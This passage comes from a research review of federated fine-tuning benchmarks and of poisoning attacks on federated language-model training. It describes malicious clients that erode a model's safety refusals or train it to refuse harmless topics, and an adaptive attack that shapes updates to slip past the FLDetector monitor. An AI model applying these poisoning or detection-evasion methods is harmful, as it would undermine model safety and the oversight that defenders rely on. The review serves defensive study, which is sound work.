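FedLLM-Bench compares local training, in which one client fine-tunes alone, with FedAvg and six of its variants. FedProx penalises a client's model for moving far from the shared model, and SCAFFOLD corrects for drift during each client's training. FedAvgM, FedAdagrad, FedYogi and FedAdam use information from earlier rounds when the server updates the shared model.

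The main instruction-tuning experiments used Llama2-7B with LoRA. The server drew between 3 and 10 clients per round, depending on the dataset. On Fed-ChatbotPA, it drew 10 of 747 clients in each of 200 rounds. The average client therefore took part fewer than three times, which would have left FoolsGold with few past updates to compare.

The benchmark's six measures are MT-Bench, the Vicuna benchmark (which resembles MT-Bench), MMLU, HumanEval (a programming test), AdvBench and Ref-GPT4, in which GPT-4 rates answers to 50 unseen questions against reference answers. Not every experiment used all six.

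The table compares utility scores from five experiments. All scores are on scales up to 10.

| Experiment and measure | Local training | FedAvg | Range of all seven federated methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fed-Aya, Ref-GPT4, mean of eight languages | 3.13–4.66 | 4.90 | 4.71–4.97 |
| Fed-ChatbotIT, mean of three graded tests | 5.00 | 5.51 | 5.34–5.51 |
| Fed-WildChat, single-turn, MT-1 | 4.15 | 4.81 | 4.52–4.86 |
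| Fed-WildChat, multi-turn, MT-Bench | 3.27 | 3.99 | 3.65–3.99 |
| Fed-ChatbotPA, MT-1 | 4.12 | 4.44 | 4.31–4.71 |

Every federated method scored higher than local training in these comparisons, but not every group of users benefited. On Fed-Aya, a model trained on one Arabic-speaking client's data scored 2.55 in Arabic, compared with 2.50 for FedAvg. When only clients with the same language trained together, the Arabic score rose to 3.30, but the Portuguese score fell from 4.95 to 4.10.

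The local baseline is also uncertain. For Fed-ChatbotIT and Fed-ChatbotPA, Ye, Ge and colleagues trained local models for two randomly chosen clients and averaged the results. In a separate experiment on WildChat, two locally trained models scored 3.54 and 4.09 on MT-Bench. The 0.55 difference is larger than the gap between the best and worst federated methods in any row of the table, so the measured benefit of federation depends partly on which clients are chosen.

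Ranking the federated methods is even harder. SCAFFOLD had the highest score on Fed-Aya, FedProx on single-turn WildChat, FedAvgM on Fed-ChatbotPA, and FedAvg in the other two experiments. Ye, Ge and colleagues ran each experiment only once because of the cost, so they could not estimate how much the scores would change by chance. Tuning also affected the order. New settings raised FedAdam's Vicuna score on single-turn WildChat from 8.03 to 8.35, above every other method in the original comparison.

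The choice of base model had a larger effect than the choice of federated method. Replacing Llama2-7B with Mistral-7B raised FedAvg's MT-1 score on single-turn WildChat from 4.81 to 6.08, while the federated methods differed by only 0.34 on the same measure with Llama2-7B.

#### Safety without attackers

Ye, Ge and colleagues reported AdvBench scores only for preference alignment. They started from Alpaca-7B, which had already been instruction-tuned, and trained it to favour the answers that users preferred. All clients in this experiment were honest.

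| Method | MT-1 | Safety rate on AdvBench | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B before training | 3.96 | 9.4% | 40.41 |
| Local training | 4.12 | 11.0% | 38.26 |
| FedAvg | 4.44 | 16.2% | 39.70 |
| SCAFFOLD | 4.53 | 16.0% | 39.94 |
| FedAvgM | 4.71 | 13.3% | 39.78 |
| FedAdagrad | 4.40 | 11.0% | 40.30 |

Federated preference alignment improved both utility and safety relative to Alpaca-7B, but slightly reduced knowledge as measured by MMLU. Methods with higher utility were not always safer. FedAvgM scored highest on MT-1, the utility measure, while FedAvg had the highest safety rate. FedAdagrad scored higher than local training on MT-1 but no higher on safety.

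Even the best model complied with most harmful requests. Its safety rate was 16.2%, so an attack could lower the rate by at most 16.2 percentage points. In Ye, Chai and colleagues' experiment on LMSYS-Chat, by contrast, the keyword safety rate fell by almost 40 points. A benchmark meant to detect safety attacks therefore needs a clean baseline that refuses most harmful requests.

The FedLLM-Bench experiments also do not show how instruction tuning affects safety, although three of the four datasets are for instruction tuning. Ye, Ge and colleagues acknowledge that they did not cover safety alignment comprehensively.

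### Four domains and a public ranking: FlowerTune

Flower (2024), the developer of a widely used federated learning framework, announced a public leaderboard for federated fine-tuning in October 2024. *FlowerTune* (Gao, Scamarcia and colleagues, 2025), presented at NeurIPS 2025, used the leaderboard's training and evaluation code to compare 26 base models of up to 14 billion parameters.

The benchmark has four challenges:

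| Challenge | Training data | Clients | Clients per round | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General language | 52,000 instructions with answers written by GPT-4 | 20 | 4 | MMLU |
| Finance | 76,800 texts labelled by sentiment | 50 | 10 | Three sentiment datasets |
| Medicine | 34,000 medical flashcards | 20 | 4 | PubMedQA and three other question sets |
| Coding | 20,000 programming exercises | 10 | 2 | MBPP, HumanEval, and MultiPL-E in JavaScript and C++ |

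The first three challenges measure accuracy. Coding uses pass@1, the share of problems for which the model's first program is correct. All four have clear right answers, so their scores do not depend on a language model judge.

Gao and colleagues divided each training dataset into roughly equal shards. These shards are simpler to reproduce than FedLLM-Bench's natural splits, but they remove the large differences in data quantity that real clients have. FedProx and FedAvgM are meant to help when clients differ, so they may have little opportunity to improve on FedAvg in this benchmark.

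In the comparison of base models, every model trained for 15 rounds with the same settings. Clients used DoRA, a variant of LoRA that treats the length and direction of the weights separately. Each selected client took at most ten steps per round, with 16 examples per step. In the general-language challenge, with four clients per round, the whole run could cover at most 9,600 examples, or 18% of the training data. The maximum was 31% in finance, 28% in medicine and 24% in coding. After so little training, a model's score probably depends heavily on what it could do beforehand.

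The results fit this explanation. The next table compares the effect of the aggregation rule with that of the base model. To compare aggregation rules, Gao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with FedAvg, FedProx, FedAvgM and FlexLoRA, which is designed for clients with different resources. The last column covers 13 models that had already been instruction-tuned.

| Challenge | Four aggregation rules, one base model | 13 base models, same training settings |
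|---|---|---|
| General language | 37.06–42.92% | 1.03–64.50% |
| Finance | 65.40–68.31% | 36.95–84.21% |
| Medicine | 22.73–25.02% | 10.81–62.25% |
| Coding | 43.47–46.77% | 6.57–53.29% |

Gao and colleagues concluded that the base model matters far more than the aggregation rule. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct led in general language, and Gemma2-9B-Instruct led in the other three challenges. DoRA and ordinary LoRA gave similar results, and neither led in every challenge.

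Automatically scored tests such as MMLU measure both knowledge and adherence to the expected answer format, so the lowest scores do not necessarily reflect a lack of knowledge. Random guessing on MMLU's four-option questions gives about 25%, but Llama3.2-1B-Instruct scored 1.03%, which suggests that it rarely answered in a form the scoring program could parse.

Gao and colleagues also report that instruction-tuned models consistently outperformed their untuned counterparts, but Qwen2.5-7B is a clear exception. Its instruction-tuned version scored higher than the untuned version in general language (64.50% vs. 42.79%) but lower in finance (37.20% vs. 66.12%) and coding. The comparison tables list scores only after federated fine-tuning, so it is unclear whether training caused these differences or the models had them from the start. The tables also lack a local-training baseline, which is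 needed to measure how much clients gained from working together.

#### Resource limits and the current leaderboard

Gao and colleagues recorded how much data the server and clients exchanged and how much GPU memory each client needed. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, total communication ranged from 6 GB in coding to 30 GB in finance, where more clients took part in each round. Every model up to 14 billion parameters fit in 80 GB of memory, and the smallest needed less than 10 GB.

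Flower's *LLM Leaderboard* limits base models to 13 billion parameters and communication to 200 GB over the whole training run, but its general-language board includes Phi-4, which has 14 billion. Participants may change the base model, training method and aggregation rule together, so a higher rank does not show which change was responsible.

Flower's *Code LLM Leaderboard* has 20 entries. Qwen3-8B leads with an average of 65.27%, in a submission dated 14 January 2026. The organisers' two baselines score 28.33% and 27.36%. Llama3.1-Aloe-Beta-8B leads Flower's *Medical LLM Leaderboard* with 63.57%, also from January 2026. The second-place model, which its provider had trained on medical data before the federated fine-tuning began, scores 63.12%. InternLM3-8B-Instruct leads Flower's general-language board, the *NLP LLM Leaderboard*, with 69.19% from March 2025.

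Flower ranks submissions by their average score, which can hide large differences between tests. One version of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct has the coding board's highest JavaScript score, 72.67%, but scores only 27.43% on HumanEval. Its average of 56.08% puts it in fourth place. If safety were included in such an average, a high coding score could offset a poor safety score.

FlowerTune includes neither attackers nor harmful requests. Its small rounds would also limit which defences researchers could add. In the coding challenge, the server combines two updates per round, so taking their median is the same as averaging them. Of the four challenges, only finance has enough clients per round for Krum's guarantee to cover an attacker.

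Adding a safety test would be easier than adding a poisoning test. Participants have to upload their trained LoRA or DoRA matrices, which another researcher could combine with the base model and test on AdvBench. To measure robustness to poisoning, researchers would have to repeat the training with malicious clients.

### Coverage of the three properties

Results from these benchmarks cannot fill one another's gaps. FedSecurity and FlowerTune both use PubMedQA, for example, but Han and colleagues report test loss under attack, whereas Gao and colleagues report accuracy without one. FedLLM-Bench's safety scores come from Alpaca-7B, which neither of the other two benchmarks tested. The table shows what the published language-model experiments measured:

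| Benchmark | Utility | Poisoning | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedSecurity | Accuracy for BERT; test loss for Pythia-1B | One backdoor and one Byzantine attack, each against Multi-Krum only; no attack success rate | Not measured |
| FedLLM-Bench | MT-Bench, Vicuna, Ref-GPT4, MMLU and HumanEval | No malicious clients | AdvBench, for preference alignment only |
| FlowerTune | Accuracy in general language, finance and medicine; pass@1 in coding | No malicious clients | Not measured |

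## The 2024 safety attack and the arrival of a safety score

None of these three benchmarks tested attackers, utility and safety together. Ye and colleagues did so in a June 2024 paper and presented an expanded version at ICLR 2025. According to their abstract, the attack lowers the safety rate by 70%, existing defences recover at most 4 percentage points, and extra training by the server recovers up to 69. The paper's tables are consistent with the general pattern but not with the exact figures.

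### The attack and the test

Each attacker controls one client and can train on any data, but follows the normal training procedure and sends the result unaltered. The attacker does not need to know the aggregation rule or the other clients' data.

Honest clients hold ordinary requests with helpful answers and harmful requests with safe answers, while attackers hold harmful requests with harmful answers. Ye and colleagues took some of the attackers' examples from BeaverTails, a dataset in which human annotators marked each answer as safe or unsafe. They generated others with a language model and called that collection MaliciousGen.

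The main runs use the setup described earlier, in which three of ten clients participate in each round. Seven of the clients are honest and three are attackers. Training starts from the pre-trained Llama2-7B, not the chat version that Meta had trained to refuse harmful requests. The shared model therefore has to learn most of its refusals from the honest clients' conversations, and the attackers interfere with that learning.

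*PEFT-as-an-Attack! Jailbreaking Language Models during Federated Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (Li, Ngai and colleagues, 2024) studied the other case, in which the model is already safe when training begins. In experiments with four chat models, honest clients trained on mathematics or medical exam questions. A small group of malicious clients reached attack success rates of up to 80%, although the clients trained less than 1% of the parameters.

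Ye and colleagues list four datasets for honest clients, but their main comparison uses only LMSYS-Chat and WildChat. Dromedary-verbose appears in one analysis of client updates, and none of the tables has results for Wizard-evol. Ye and colleagues describe three safety benchmarks, but these are three judges (the keyword rule, MD-Judge and the reward model) scoring answers to the same AdvBench requests, so agreement among them is not evidence about other kinds of harmful request. MT-1 is the only measure of helpfulness in the main comparison.

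They tested six existing defences. Five are rules from the earlier literature: the median, the trimmed mean, Krum, DnC and FoolsGold. The sixth, Residual, gives less weight to clients whose parameters lie far from a robust regression line. Each cell below gives the safety rate in per cent, first by the keyword rule and then by MD-Judge.

| | LMSYS-Chat, BeaverTails attack | WildChat, BeaverTails attack | LMSYS-Chat, MaliciousGen attack | WildChat, MaliciousGen attack |
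|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean baseline | 82.88 / 66.15 | 79.04 / 43.27 | 82.88 / 66.15 | 79.04 / 43.27 |
| FedAvg | 49.81 / 25.96 | 38.65 / 12.31 | 43.27 / 11.35 | 30.58 / 5.78 |
| Median | 48.65 / 23.85 | 41.35 / 10.58 | 48.27 / 13.65 | 40.00 / 10.19 |
| Trimmed mean | 45.96 / 26.35 | 41.35 / 14.04 | 41.92 / 9.62 | 31.92 / 5.96 |
| Krum | 55.38 / 27.88 | 40.00 / 9.42 | 50.38 / 16.73 | 39.04 / 7.89 |
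| DnC | 55.96 / 25.38 | 41.15 / 7.12 | 49.04 / 12.12 | 45.58 / 9.04 |
| FoolsGold | 46.92 / 25.00 | 37.50 / 10.96 | 41.54 / 12.12 | 30.78 / 6.35 |
| Residual | 47.50 / 23.65 | 37.50 / 10.77 | 44.23 / 10.19 | 31.54 / 6.15 |

The attack lowered the keyword rate by 33 to 48 points and the MD-Judge rate by 31 to 55 points. The 70% in the abstract may be a relative figure, since no setting shows a fall of 70 points but the MD-Judge rate lost between 61% and 87% of its original value.

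The claim that existing defences recover at most 4 points is also inexact. DnC recovered 15 points on WildChat with MaliciousGen when measured by the keyword rule, and Krum recovered 5.4 on LMSYS-Chat with the same attack when measured by MD-Judge. But no defence came close to the clean baseline. Measured by MD-Judge, 11 of the 24 defended models were less safe than the undefended one.

Many of the differences between defences are too small to interpret. Nearly all the rates are multiples of 1/520, which matches the 520 requests in the usual version of AdvBench. With 520 answers per model and rates near 50%, two models have to differ by about 6 points before sampling error becomes an unlikely explanation. Results also vary by chance between training runs, and the tables give only one value per setting.

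Helpfulness changed much less than safety. The attack lowered MT-1 by 0.35 at most, on WildChat with MaliciousGen, and left it at 4.19 on LMSYS-Chat with the same attack data. The robust rules sometimes lowered MT-1 more than the attack did. In that LMSYS-Chat setting, the trimmed mean reduced it to 3.71 and also had the lowest MD-Judge rate. Without attackers, all six rules scored between 4.36 and 4.70 on WildChat, compared with 4.75 for FedAvg. Differences of about 0.1 mean little, however, because what appears to be the same model scores 4.23 in one table and 4.14 in another.

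The attack also worked outside the main setting. Mistral-7B's keyword safety rate fell from 89.81% to 45.77%, while its MT-1 score fell only from 5.26 to 5.15. With 100 clients, 30 of them malicious, the MD-Judge rate fell from 54.62% to 9.42%. When the honest clients' data was half conversations and half programming exercises, the attack reduced the number of HumanEval problems solved from 28 to 24 out of 164 (17.07% to 14.63%).

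### Why the robust rules recovered so little

Ye and colleagues attribute the failure to the similarity between honest and malicious training. In an image task, an attacker who labels cats as dogs trains the model to contradict what honest clients teach it. But training on harmful answers teaches the model to reply directly and in detail, which honest clients also teach it with ordinary requests. The honest and malicious updates should then point in similar directions, and would be hard to tell apart with a rule that compares distances or angles.

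To test this, they set up ten clients in five pairs. Three pairs held different honest datasets and two held attack data. After round 100, they measured the cosine similarity between every two updates and found no separate clusters of honest and malicious clients. Krum gave two honest clients a weight of zero, and all four rules they examined still gave some weight to attackers.

This is weaker evidence than it looks. The honest clients had three different datasets, so their updates may have differed from one another as much as from the attackers' updates, even if the attack pushed the model in a distinct direction. Round 100 was also the last round, when the learning rate was near its minimum and the model had already learned from both kinds of data. Earlier updates could have been easier to separate.

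The main comparison supports the explanation better. All its honest clients drew their examples from a single dataset, which should have made an unusual update easier to spot, and the rules still recovered little. But the server combined only three updates per round, too few for Krum's guarantee to apply. With three updates, a trimmed mean that drops the highest and lowest values is the median, so the gaps between the trimmed-mean and median rows must come from a different trimming setting or from chance.

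A further test, using WildChat and BeaverTails, varied the number of attackers among the ten clients. The last four columns of the table give the keyword safety rate in per cent, and the final one is for the server-side repair discussed below. The clean baseline is 79.04%.

| Attackers | Rounds with a majority of attackers | FedAvg | Krum | DnC | FedAvg, then repair with data from an external model |
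|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 54.81 | 47.69 | 47.88 | 75.77 |
| 2 | 7% | 36.15 | 53.08 | 56.73 | 74.23 |
| 3 | 18% | 38.65 | 40.00 | 41.15 | 82.12 |
| 4 | 33% | 34.04 | 36.92 | 34.23 | 77.69 |

One attacker, present in only 30% of rounds, lowered the rate by 24 points. With two attackers, Krum and DnC recovered 17 and 21 points, far more than the 4 points given in the abstract. The gain nearly vanished with three or four attackers, as it would if the rules needed an honest majority in most rounds. But this can't fully explain the results, because both rules did worse than plain averaging (FedAvg) against a single attacker, who can never form a majority. FedAvg also scored lower with two attackers than with three, which suggests that separate runs can differ by several points by chance.

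Later results show that the base model matters too. Tao and colleagues repeated the comparison with three attackers among ten clients and three participants per round. On Llama3.1-8B, no existing defence raised the MD-Judge rate by more than 6 points. On Qwen2.5-7B, with LMSYS-Chat and MaliciousGen, FLAME raised it from 31.35% to 69.23% and DnC raised it to 63.27%. Both defences therefore helped even with only three participants per round, though the rate stayed well below the clean rate of 96.73%.

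The similarity that Ye and colleagues describe is therefore not a fixed property of safety attacks. Their test also shows only that the updates form no obvious groups, and Tao and colleagues report that a classifier that has seen examples of both kinds of update can tell them apart. *FedDetox* (2026), a study of clients who unknowingly contribute toxic text, nevertheless treats the failure of robust aggregation as a general finding and describes unaligned instructions as a threat that traditional rules fail to defend against.

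### Repair by the server after aggregation

Ye and colleagues considered the attackers too hard to identify, so they proposed to leave them in the training and correct the finished model. After the last round, the server trains the combined LoRA matrices for another 500 steps on 1,000 examples. Some examples pair harmful requests with safe answers, and others pair ordinary requests with helpful answers so that the model does not learn to refuse everything.

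The repair data can come from three places:

- **An existing dataset.** The server samples ordinary examples and safe answers to harmful requests from data it already has.
- **An external model.** A separate language model writes harmful and ordinary requests. It then answers the harmful ones with a reminder that they are dangerous, and the ordinary ones directly.
- **The attacked model itself.** The server uses the same procedure but has the model it is about to repair write the data.

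The table gives the MD-Judge safety rate in per cent, followed by MT-1.

| | LMSYS-Chat, BeaverTails attack | WildChat, BeaverTails attack | LMSYS-Chat, MaliciousGen attack | WildChat, MaliciousGen attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean baseline | 66.15 / 4.19 | 43.27 / 4.75 | 66.15 / 4.19 | 43.27 / 4.75 |
| Attacked, no repair | 25.96 / 4.14 | 12.31 / 4.54 | 11.35 / 4.19 | 5.78 / 4.40 |
| Existing dataset | 44.23 / 4.11 | 17.50 / 4.85 | 34.32 / 4.19 | 13.27 / 4.61 |
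| External model | 84.23 / 4.23 | 82.12 / 4.33 | 83.08 / 4.18 | 72.50 / 4.13 |
| Attacked model itself | 72.88 / 3.73 | 57.69 / 4.39 | 72.69 / 3.89 | 62.12 / 4.33 |

Repair with an external model's data raised the MD-Judge rate by 58 to 72 points, and the top of that range is slightly above the 69 in the abstract. By the keyword rule, the gain was only 28 to 47 points, and the repaired model stayed below the clean baseline in three of the four settings. The repaired models may be refusing in words that the keyword rule does not recognise.

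Ye and colleagues write that the repair does not compromise helpfulness, which holds on LMSYS-Chat when an external model generates the repair data. On WildChat, the same repair left MT-1 scores 0.42 and 0.62 below the clean baseline. When the attacked model generated its own repair data, MT-1 scores on LMSYS-Chat fell by 0.41 and 0.30 relative to the unrepaired model. Repair with the existing dataset preserved helpfulness best but recovered the least safety.

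In a WildChat run without attackers, repair with the external model's data raised the model's MD-Judge rate from 43.27% to 74.62% and lowered its MT-1 score from 4.75 to 4.24. The two attacked WildChat models had similar scores after repair, with MD-Judge rates of 82.12% and 72.50% and MT-1 scores of 4.33 and 4.13. The repair therefore seems to act as ordinary safety training, whether or not anyone has attacked the model. It is fairer to compare a repaired model with a clean model that has had the same repair than with the clean baseline, which lacks that training.

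The choice of aggregation rule also matters little once the server repairs the model. Ye and colleagues applied the repair after FedAvg and after each of the six defences, on LMSYS-Chat with BeaverTails. All seven models then scored between 82% and 88% on MD-Judge. Krum had the highest rate before the repair and the lowest after it.

The server needs suitable data or a model that can write it, and enough computing power for the extra training. Ye and colleagues ran each experiment on a single consumer graphics card. They describe the repair as taking a few steps, but it takes 500. That is half the length of the federated training, in which the shared model goes through 100 rounds of ten local steps. The server does not need to know how many attackers there are. It also never inspects an individual update, so the repair is compatible with secure aggregation. The server must be trustworthy,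 however, because whoever runs it decides which requests the model should refuse.

Safety training after aggregation may reduce utility more when clients want a model for a specialised task. Li and colleagues also used it, starting from chat models. It brought the attack success rate below 10% but greatly reduced accuracy on the task the clients had trained the model for. Ye and colleagues found no such loss in their programming test, where the repaired model solved 29 HumanEval problems and the clean one 28. But with scores this low, the test could hardly have shown a large decline.

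### Repair data and test requests

Repair trains the model on data that closely resemble the test later used to score its safety. The server produces these data by asking a language model for questions that a malicious user would ask a chatbot to obtain dangerous information, and one example in the description concerns hacking into a phone. The AdvBench requests in the test are similar in that they are short, direct and openly harmful.

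Training on such requests is a sensible way to make a model refuse them, but it limits what the score can show. A high rate on AdvBench is good evidence that the model now refuses blunt requests, and much weaker evidence that it refuses requests the user disguises as fiction, spreads over several turns or writes in another language. The test would miss any effect of the attack that survived in those cases. Ye and colleagues report no check for overlap between the repair data and AdvBench, and no test on a second collection of harmful requests.

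The results are consistent with some benefit from similar wording. Existing datasets, which the server did not generate, raised the MD-Judge rate by only 5 to 23 points. But these datasets may also have contained fewer harmful requests or worse answers, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of wording.

A second overlap is between the generated repair and attack data, which, according to the appendix, use the same harmful questions and differ only in the answers. A real server would not know the attackers' questions, so this could have made the repair look better against MaliciousGen than it would be in practice. However, this effect isn't visible in the scores. After repair with the external model's data, the models attacked with MaliciousGen had MD-Judge rates of 83.08% and 72.50%, no higher than the 84.23% and 82.12% of those attacked with BeaverTails.

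The ordinary half of the repair data is generated to contain practical everyday questions, such as how to convert dollars to euros. A model can learn to distinguish these from questions about phone hacking and still refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous. None of the experiments counted such refusals, so part of the safety gain could be overcaution.

### FedLLM-Attack as a template

Ye and colleagues released their code under the name FedLLM-Attack. Tao and colleagues built their 2026 experiments on it and kept most of the design:

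| | Ye and colleagues | Tao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Clients in the main runs | 10, of which 3 per round | Same |
| Data and training | 500 examples per client, 10 local steps, 100 rounds | Same |
| Honest data in the main runs | LMSYS-Chat or WildChat | Same |
| Attack data | BeaverTails or MaliciousGen | Same |
| Safety measures | Three judges on AdvBench | Same |
| Base models | Llama2-7B, Mistral-7B | Llama3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B |
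| LoRA rank | 32 | 8 |
| Maximum text length | 512 tokens | 256 tokens |
| Share of attackers | 10–40% | 20–50% |
| Repair by the server | Tested | Not tested |

The shared design makes experiments easier to repeat, but studies that use it also inherit its choices. With three participants per round, many robust aggregation rules run outside the conditions they were designed for, so a new defence may beat them easily. Every client has the same amount of data, whereas FedLLM-Bench found large differences among real users. The attackers train only on harmful examples, and they do not alter their updates or adapt to the defence. An attacker who mixed a few harmful examples into ordinary conversations might do less damage but be harder to detect.

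Tao and colleagues compare their new defence with FedAvg and seven robust aggregation rules, but not with repairing the model after training, the one approach that had worked well in the original experiments. Their results therefore cannot show whether filtering out attackers during training is better than repairing the model afterwards.

The template's safety score also misses attacks that make a model refuse harmless requests. In *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025), each client likewise holds 500 instruction examples, but the malicious clients train the shared model to refuse requests on a topic of their choice. AdvBench contains only harmful requests, so refusing every question about a harmless topic would not lower a model's safety rate. MT-1 would reveal the attack only if its questions included that topic.

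## Audits and unified poisoning benchmarks, 2025–2026

The robust aggregation rules that Ye and colleagues tested on language models were known for their results on image classifiers. In February 2025, Khan and colleagues surveyed 50 papers on defences against poisoning and concluded that many of the defences had passed only easy tests. That year, other researchers built larger benchmarks to run many attacks and defences under the same conditions. In March 2026, another group argued that researchers had also overrated the attacks.

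### Six pitfalls in 50 defence papers

Khan and colleagues recorded the datasets, client data, training algorithms, attacks and measures in each paper. They identified six choices that can mislead readers:

| Pitfall | How common | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Easy datasets | About 30% use only MNIST | Attacks barely lower accuracy, so a weak defence looks strong |
| Similar client data | About 50% give all clients data from the same distribution | Malicious updates stand out more than they would in practice |
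| Slow training | About 40% use FedSGD, in which clients send an update after every training step | The attacker has more rounds in which to do damage |
| Limited settings | Only 24% test the cross-device setting | Results from a few dozen clients may not apply to millions of phones |
| Weak attacks | About 40% rely on simple attacks, such as random noise or flipped labels | Nobody has seriously tried to get past the defence |
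| Accuracy of the shared model only | Only 4% report results for individual clients | The average hides clients for whom the model works badly |

These pitfalls bias results in different directions. Easy data, similar clients and weak attacks make a defence look better than it is, while slow training and small federations tend to exaggerate the effect of an attack. For example, a 20% share of attackers means two clients in a consortium of ten, but about 60,000 devices in a federation of 300,000.

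The choice of accuracy measure can also make an attack look milder than it is. Khan and colleagues removed 90% of the training images from nine of the ten classes in CIFAR-10, then attacked a model that used the trimmed mean. Its overall accuracy was 48%, higher than the 42.66% under attack with balanced data. But its accuracy averaged across the ten classes was only 27%. The model still recognised the common class fairly well, and that class dominated the overall figure.

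### Three defences under changed conditions

Khan and colleagues re-tested three defences that work at different stages. The trimmed mean acts when the server combines updates. FLDetector predicts each client's next update from its past ones and removes clients whose actual updates differ too much from the prediction. FedRecover is used after an attack. The server, which has kept every update from the original training, drops the clients it has identified as malicious and estimates how training would have gone without them.

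In most tests, 20% of clients were malicious and used Stat-Opt, a 2020 attack that treats choosing a malicious update as an optimisation problem. Dyn-Opt, a later attack by Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, fits the update to the data in each round. FEMNIST is a dataset of handwritten characters, divided among clients by writer.

| Defence | Change in the setup | Result before | Result after |
|---|---|---|---|
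| Trimmed mean | MNIST to CIFAR-10 | Attack lowers accuracy by 1–2% | Attack lowers accuracy by up to 50% |
| Trimmed mean | Mild to strong heterogeneity, Fashion MNIST | 80% accuracy under attack | 59% |
| Trimmed mean | Stat-Opt to Dyn-Opt, strong heterogeneity | 59% accuracy under attack | 51% |
| Trimmed mean | FedSGD to FedAvg, MNIST | Attack lowers accuracy by 15 points | 2 points |
| FedRecover | MNIST to CIFAR-10 | Recovered model is 1 point below the original | 19 points below |
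| FLDetector | MNIST to FEMNIST | Misses no attackers | Misses all attackers |
| FLDetector | Ordinary to adaptive attack, MNIST | Misses no attackers | Misses 80–100% |

Heterogeneity has the clearest effect. Without an attack, the same increase in heterogeneity lowered the trimmed mean's accuracy only from 88% to 86%, so most of the 21-point loss comes from the attack.

The changes of dataset are harder to interpret because other settings changed too. FedRecover ran with FedSGD on MNIST and with FedAvg on CIFAR-10. The switch to FedAvg probably doesn't explain the loss, since FedAvg improved FedRecover's results in a separate test. The comparison between FedSGD and FedAvg is also limited, because some attacks in the Blades experiments did more damage when clients took several steps per round.

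Restarting training without the malicious clients can work better than FedRecover. In one comparison with equal communication, restarting reached about 80% accuracy and FedRecover reached about 76%. Both methods require the server to identify the attackers. When 30% of the attackers stayed in and 30% of the honest clients were wrongly excluded, FedRecover reached only 67%, compared with an original accuracy of 82%.

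The cross-device test used next-word prediction on posts from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, with 342,477 users as clients. Stat-Opt substantially degraded plain averaging when 20% of clients were malicious, but had no effect below 2%. This was the only language task in the audit, and the model was a small recurrent network with a vocabulary of 10,000 words. The attack was also untargeted. A backdoor might succeed with a smaller share of malicious clients, because it needs to change the model's behaviour on only a few inputs.

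### An attack designed for FLDetector

Khan and colleagues built their adaptive attack from FLDetector's own prediction formula:

$$\hat{u}_t = u_{t-1} + H_t(\theta_t - \theta_{t-1})$$

Here $u_{t-1}$ is the client's previous update, $\theta_t$ is the current shared model, and $H_t$ estimates how updates change as the model moves. The server measures the distance between the predicted update and the one it receives. It averages this distance over recent rounds to score each client, groups the clients by score, and removes the group with the higher average score.

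A malicious client can compute much the same prediction. It then sends $\hat{u}_t + P$, where $P$ is a harmful change whose length matches the average distance between clients' predicted and actual updates. Suppose the prediction for one parameter is +0.08 and clients typically deviate from their predictions by 0.03. If the attacker sends +0.05, its score is no higher than an average client's.

The researchers tried this attack on 32 combinations of four datasets, two training algorithms and four shares of attackers. FLDetector missed every attacker in 20 of them and caught every attacker in only two. It also removed many honest clients when training used FedSGD. On Fashion MNIST with 20% attackers, it removed 62% of the honest clients and left 30% of the attackers in place.

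Eight of the 20 complete failures were on FEMNIST, where FLDetector had already missed all attackers without an adaptive attack. The MNIST results are better evidence that the adaptive attack works, because FLDetector's detection there was perfect without it. But the attacker in these tests knew other clients' updates, which it needs to choose the right length for $P$. A real attacker would have to estimate that length from the clients it controls. The results also measure only detection, and an attacker who has to stay close to the prediction may do less damage in each round.

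The modified attack on SignGuard in the Blades experiments worked on the same principle, which does not depend on images. In both cases, the researchers found the statistic that the defence checks and gave their malicious updates an ordinary value for it.

### FLPoison: the same defences against data and model poisoning

Researchers had usually tested defences against either manipulated data or manipulated updates. In *SoK*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested 17 defences against 15 attacks spanning both types. Their software, FLPoison, supports FedSGD, FedAvg and FedOpt, but the published comparison omits FedAvg. With their settings, however, FedOpt is equivalent to FedAvg with equal client weights.

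The experiments used two image datasets, divided among clients in two ways. In one, every client had the same mix of classes. In the other, a Dirichlet distribution with a parameter of 0.5 gave each client a different mix; a smaller parameter would have made the clients differ more. All clients took part in every round. The experiments covered 2,040 combinations of attack, defence and setting.

The next table averages results over both algorithms and both splits. Model poisoning covers eight attacks that alter updates. Data poisoning covers seven attacks, some of which also alter updates to strengthen a backdoor.

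| Rule | Accuracy under model poisoning, MNIST | Accuracy under model poisoning, CIFAR-10 | Attack success under data poisoning, MNIST | Attack success under data poisoning, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 62.4% | 57.2% | 76.7% | 57.9% |
| FLAME | 76.6% | 67.4% | 22.2% | 17.9% |
| FLTrust | 92.0% | 72.0% | 18.8% | 46.3% |
| DnC | 83.3% | 69.8% | 53.2% | 17.6% |
| Median | 72.5% | 68.8% | 42.4% | 54.5% |
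| Krum | 58.4% | 60.2% | 29.1% | 9.0% |
| Multi-Krum | 57.2% | 64.6% | 32.5% | 8.6% |

FLAME gave the most consistent protection against both kinds of poisoning. FLTrust was best against model poisoning, but nearly half of the data-poisoning attempts on CIFAR-10 succeeded against it. FLTrust also has an advantage over the other rules because its server trains on a small clean dataset and gives more weight to clients whose updates point in the same direction as the server's. Krum and Multi-Krum were excellent against data poisoning on CIFAR-10 but worse than the plain average against model poisoning on MNIST.

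A low attack success rate could also come with a large loss of utility. On CIFAR-10 with FedSGD and uneven client data, Krum cut the success rate of data poisoning from 62.0% to 9.4%, but its accuracy was 44.6%, compared with 55.0% for the plain average under the same attacks.

#### Rankings that changed with the algorithm

The averages conceal large differences between training algorithms. This table gives accuracy under model poisoning on MNIST:

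| Rule | FedSGD, even data | FedOpt, even data | FedSGD, uneven data | FedOpt, uneven data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 71.2% | 75.1% | 47.0% | 56.5% |
| FLTrust | 95.4% | 93.3% | 88.3% | 90.8% |
| DnC | 95.1% | 97.6% | 66.1% | 74.5% |
| FLAME | 94.4% | 85.9% | 55.0% | 70.9% |
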